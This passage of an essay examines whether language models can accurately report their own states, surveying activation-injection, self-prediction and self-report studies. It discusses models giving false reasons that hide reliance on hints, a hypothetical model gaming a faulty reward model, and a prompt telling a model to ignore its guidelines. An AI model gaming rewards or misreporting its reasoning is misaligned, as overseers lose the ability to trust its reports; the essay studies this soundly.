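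The gambling model described itself correctly every time. The coding model did so in 82% to 85% of its answers, depending on how much of the network the researchers had trained, and the word-game models did so in 56% to 72%. All of these models described themselves much more accurately than Ruth did before she saw her analyst.

It is less clear what produces these descriptions. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding a single list of numbers to a model's activations produced them about as well as retraining the model did. The added numbers may give the model a preference for risk, which it then detects and reports. Or they may just make everything to do with risk more likely, including both the gambles and the word "risk". In that case, the model would answer "risk" to a question about risk and safety for the same reason it chooses the gambles, without having found out anything about itself.

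They also looked for a shared mechanism that might let a model describe any of its own behaviours. The numbers that worked for risk had almost nothing in common with those that worked for insecure code, and using one set for the other task had little effect. So the models don't seem to have acquired a general ability to describe their own behaviour.

### A loud thought

To find out whether a state causes a report, we can change the state and see whether the report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted its activations for a similar prompt without the capitals, and used the difference as the model's representation of "all caps". He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its activations,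 added the representation during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model replied that it noticed what seemed to be an inserted thought related to loudness or shouting.

When Lindsey inserted a concept in the right layer and at the right strength, the two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named it about 20% of the time. They almost never claimed to detect one when he hadn't inserted anything. They reported the concept before they had written anything related to it, so they couldn't have worked it out by rereading their own answer, as George might.

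Lindsey counts a model's report of its own state as introspection only if the report is accurate, the state caused it, and the model represents the state *as* a state of its own. The last condition is the same thing we wanted from the monkeys, and a report can meet the first two without it. Suppose we stimulate a model in a way that makes it likely to print "love", and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then print "love" because that is now the most likely word. The answer is accurate, and the state caused it, but the model never recognised that it was in the state. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed a thought, as well as what it was thinking about, because an impulse to print "love" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes". He says that this is only indirect evidence, and that introspection usually fails.

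Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, using 821 concepts. In the most favourable layer, Qwen detected an inserted concept in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported a detection in trials without an inserted concept. But the models named the right concept at most about 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had inserted.

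If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "boat" for "ship". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual is happening and then guess what it is. Putting the right word at the start of the conversation helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them notice it, which suggests that noticing and naming work differently.

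Even Qwen's claims to detect inserted thoughts need some caution. At the settings where it did well, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, when the researchers asked about that instead. It said yes less often to absurd questions, such as whether Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow, but still did so in 16.3% of its coherent answers. Lederman and Mahowald think there is a real effect, because the model said yes more often when asked about thoughts inserted into itself than in any of these comparisons.

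A smoke alarm can detect that something is wrong without detecting what is burning. A model with only this kind of ability would be useful, but it couldn't tell us its goals. To report truthfully that it wants high scores, it would have to correctly identify what it wants.

### "I meant to say bread"

Another of Lindsey's experiments is about intention. He asked a model a question and wrote the beginning of its answer himself, including the out-of-place word "bread". When he asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. He then repeated the experiment, but added a representation of bread to the model's activations from just before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as its own and said it had meant it.

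The model's report of whether it meant a word depends on its earlier activations as well as on whether the word fits the conversation. A model that checked its plans before reporting that it meant a word would have something a little like the knowledge Anscombe's teacher has of what she is writing.

But the model was wrong to claim the word as its own. Lindsey had written "bread", and the model had not planned to write it. It made the same mistake as the people in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment. What it said was false, even though a state inside the model caused the statement. At most, the model was right that something related to bread had been happening inside it.

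It is also hard to tell whether a language model's statement about what it will do announces an intention or serves as an instruction that the model then follows. If a chatbot tells Ann that it will give the recipe in grams, it probably will, partly because that sentence is now in the text it goes on to process. We could test this by inserting the sentence ourselves. If somebody forges a promise in Ann's handwriting, she doesn't start intending to keep it. If a chatbot carried out a forged plan as readily as its own, it would seem to have little authority over what it intended, even if its announcements always came true. The first half of the bread experiment is modest evidence that some models can tell forged plans from their own.

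### Knowing better than the neighbours

People usually know their own beliefs in a way that others can't, which philosophers call *privileged access*. To test whether a language model has privileged access, researchers compare its statements about itself with another model's statements about it.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind with 21 open models. We can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, and we can also directly measure the probability it assigns to the sentence, which shows what it has learned about the language. If a model answered by introspecting, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of another model that has learned nearly the same things. The models were often right about grammar, but their answers didn't match their own probabilities any better, so the study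 found no sign of privileged access.

This is a good test of privileged access but a weaker test of authority, because the model's probabilities are more like the child's tacit rules of grammar than like Ann's belief about the rain. A speaker of English can say with full authority that she thinks a sentence is ungrammatical, though she has no idea what goes on in her head when she reads it. So a model could be bad at reporting its probabilities and still report with authority what it thinks about grammar.

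Other tests concern *temperature*, the setting that determines how often the program picks a less likely token instead of the most likely one. A high temperature makes the text stranger. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) prompts models to write factual or crazy sentences about subjects such as elephants and unicorns. This separates the two explanations well, because a crazy sentence may look like the product of a high temperature when it isn't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that in such work, a different model that sees the same prompt and text can judge the temperature just as well, so the model that wrote the text is in the same position as George when he listens to himself talk.

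*Looking Inward* (2024), however, reports that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on the same data can predict it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is hard to explain if a model knows about itself only what an observer could learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed.

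Models are worse at explaining why they gave an answer. The same survey describes an experiment with multiple-choice questions in which the right answer to every example came first. The models followed the pattern and chose the first answer, but gave other reasons for their choices. In other experiments, researchers put a hint in the prompt. Summerfield and colleagues report that the models mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of the cases in which they relied on it. But a model that is wrong about its reasons may still be right about its current aim, like the shoppers who chose between the stockings.

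### Who taught it to say "I"

A model might also say things about itself simply because it has learned those sentences. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) traces one kind of self-report back to the texts that models learn from. Šekrst asked two families of small models whether they were conscious. The developers of both families have published the training data and many intermediate versions of the models.

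The finished version of OLMo 2, a language model, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, often with a sentence beginning "As an AI language model". Šekrst found that phrase 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection similar to the model's initial training data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations that the developers used afterwards. The model began to describe itself this way after training on these conversations, which four trillion tokens of other text hadn't led it to do.

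The answers also depended heavily on how she asked. When she told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said 19 times out of 25 that it *was* conscious. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of the 25 entries described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong. Without the formatting that marks text as the assistant's turn, the model seldom referred to itself as an AI.

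Šekrst proposes that a model's statement about its own state is evidence of that state only if "I" refers to the model and the state helps to produce the statement. She argues that nobody has shown that the models she studied meet these conditions, so their denials are no better evidence than their claims. That seems right, and it also applies to "I only want to help". A developer who trains a model to say this can't then cite it as evidence that the model only wants to help.

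Knowing where a speaker learned a sentence doesn't settle whether a state now causes it. Ann learned to say "I'm thirsty" from other people, and now she says it because she is thirsty. Šekrst accepts this, so she concludes only that the models haven't met her standard yet. To show that a model meets it, researchers would have to identify a state without relying on the model's reports about itself, change that state, and find that the report changes to match. She thinks Lindsey's experiment does this in a small way, and she mentions 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues that swaps one concept for another inside a model. Her own models were much smaller than current chatbots, so her figures don't show how a current one would answer.

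### Would it change its mind?

Suppose a future model passes all these tests, and its report "I want high scores" is true and caused by that want. The model might still lack authority, like Moran's mind-reader, who knows all her own attitudes but can't avow them.

The evidence is most favourable for beliefs, since the model with the false belief about cakes may be using George's method. If good evidence about cakes changed both its recipes and what it said it believed, its statement of belief would have one important feature of an avowal, even if we didn't know whether it understood the words "I believe".

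With goals, we could start from the model that put chocolate in recipes. We might persuade it, by argument alone, that high scores from a faulty reward model aren't worth having, and ask what it now wants. If it said that it no longer cared about the scores and the chocolate disappeared, its reasons would seem to determine what it aims at. If it agreed with every word and went on adding chocolate, its sincere-sounding "I just want to write good recipes" would have no more authority than Ruth's first account of her brother. (It might also admit, like someone who can't stop smoking, that it still wanted the scores. On Finkelstein's view that could be a real avowal, but only if the statement expressed the want and didn't merely report it.)

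None of the experiments described here tests this. Ward distinguishes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them as a result from knowing facts about oneself, realising that those facts apply to oneself, and introspecting. He found some evidence of the last three in language models, but knew of no study of the first. So nobody has yet shown that a language model meets the condition for an intentional report of a goal. We can still report materially that a model aims at high scores, and the recipes are better evidence for this than the model's own statements about its goals.
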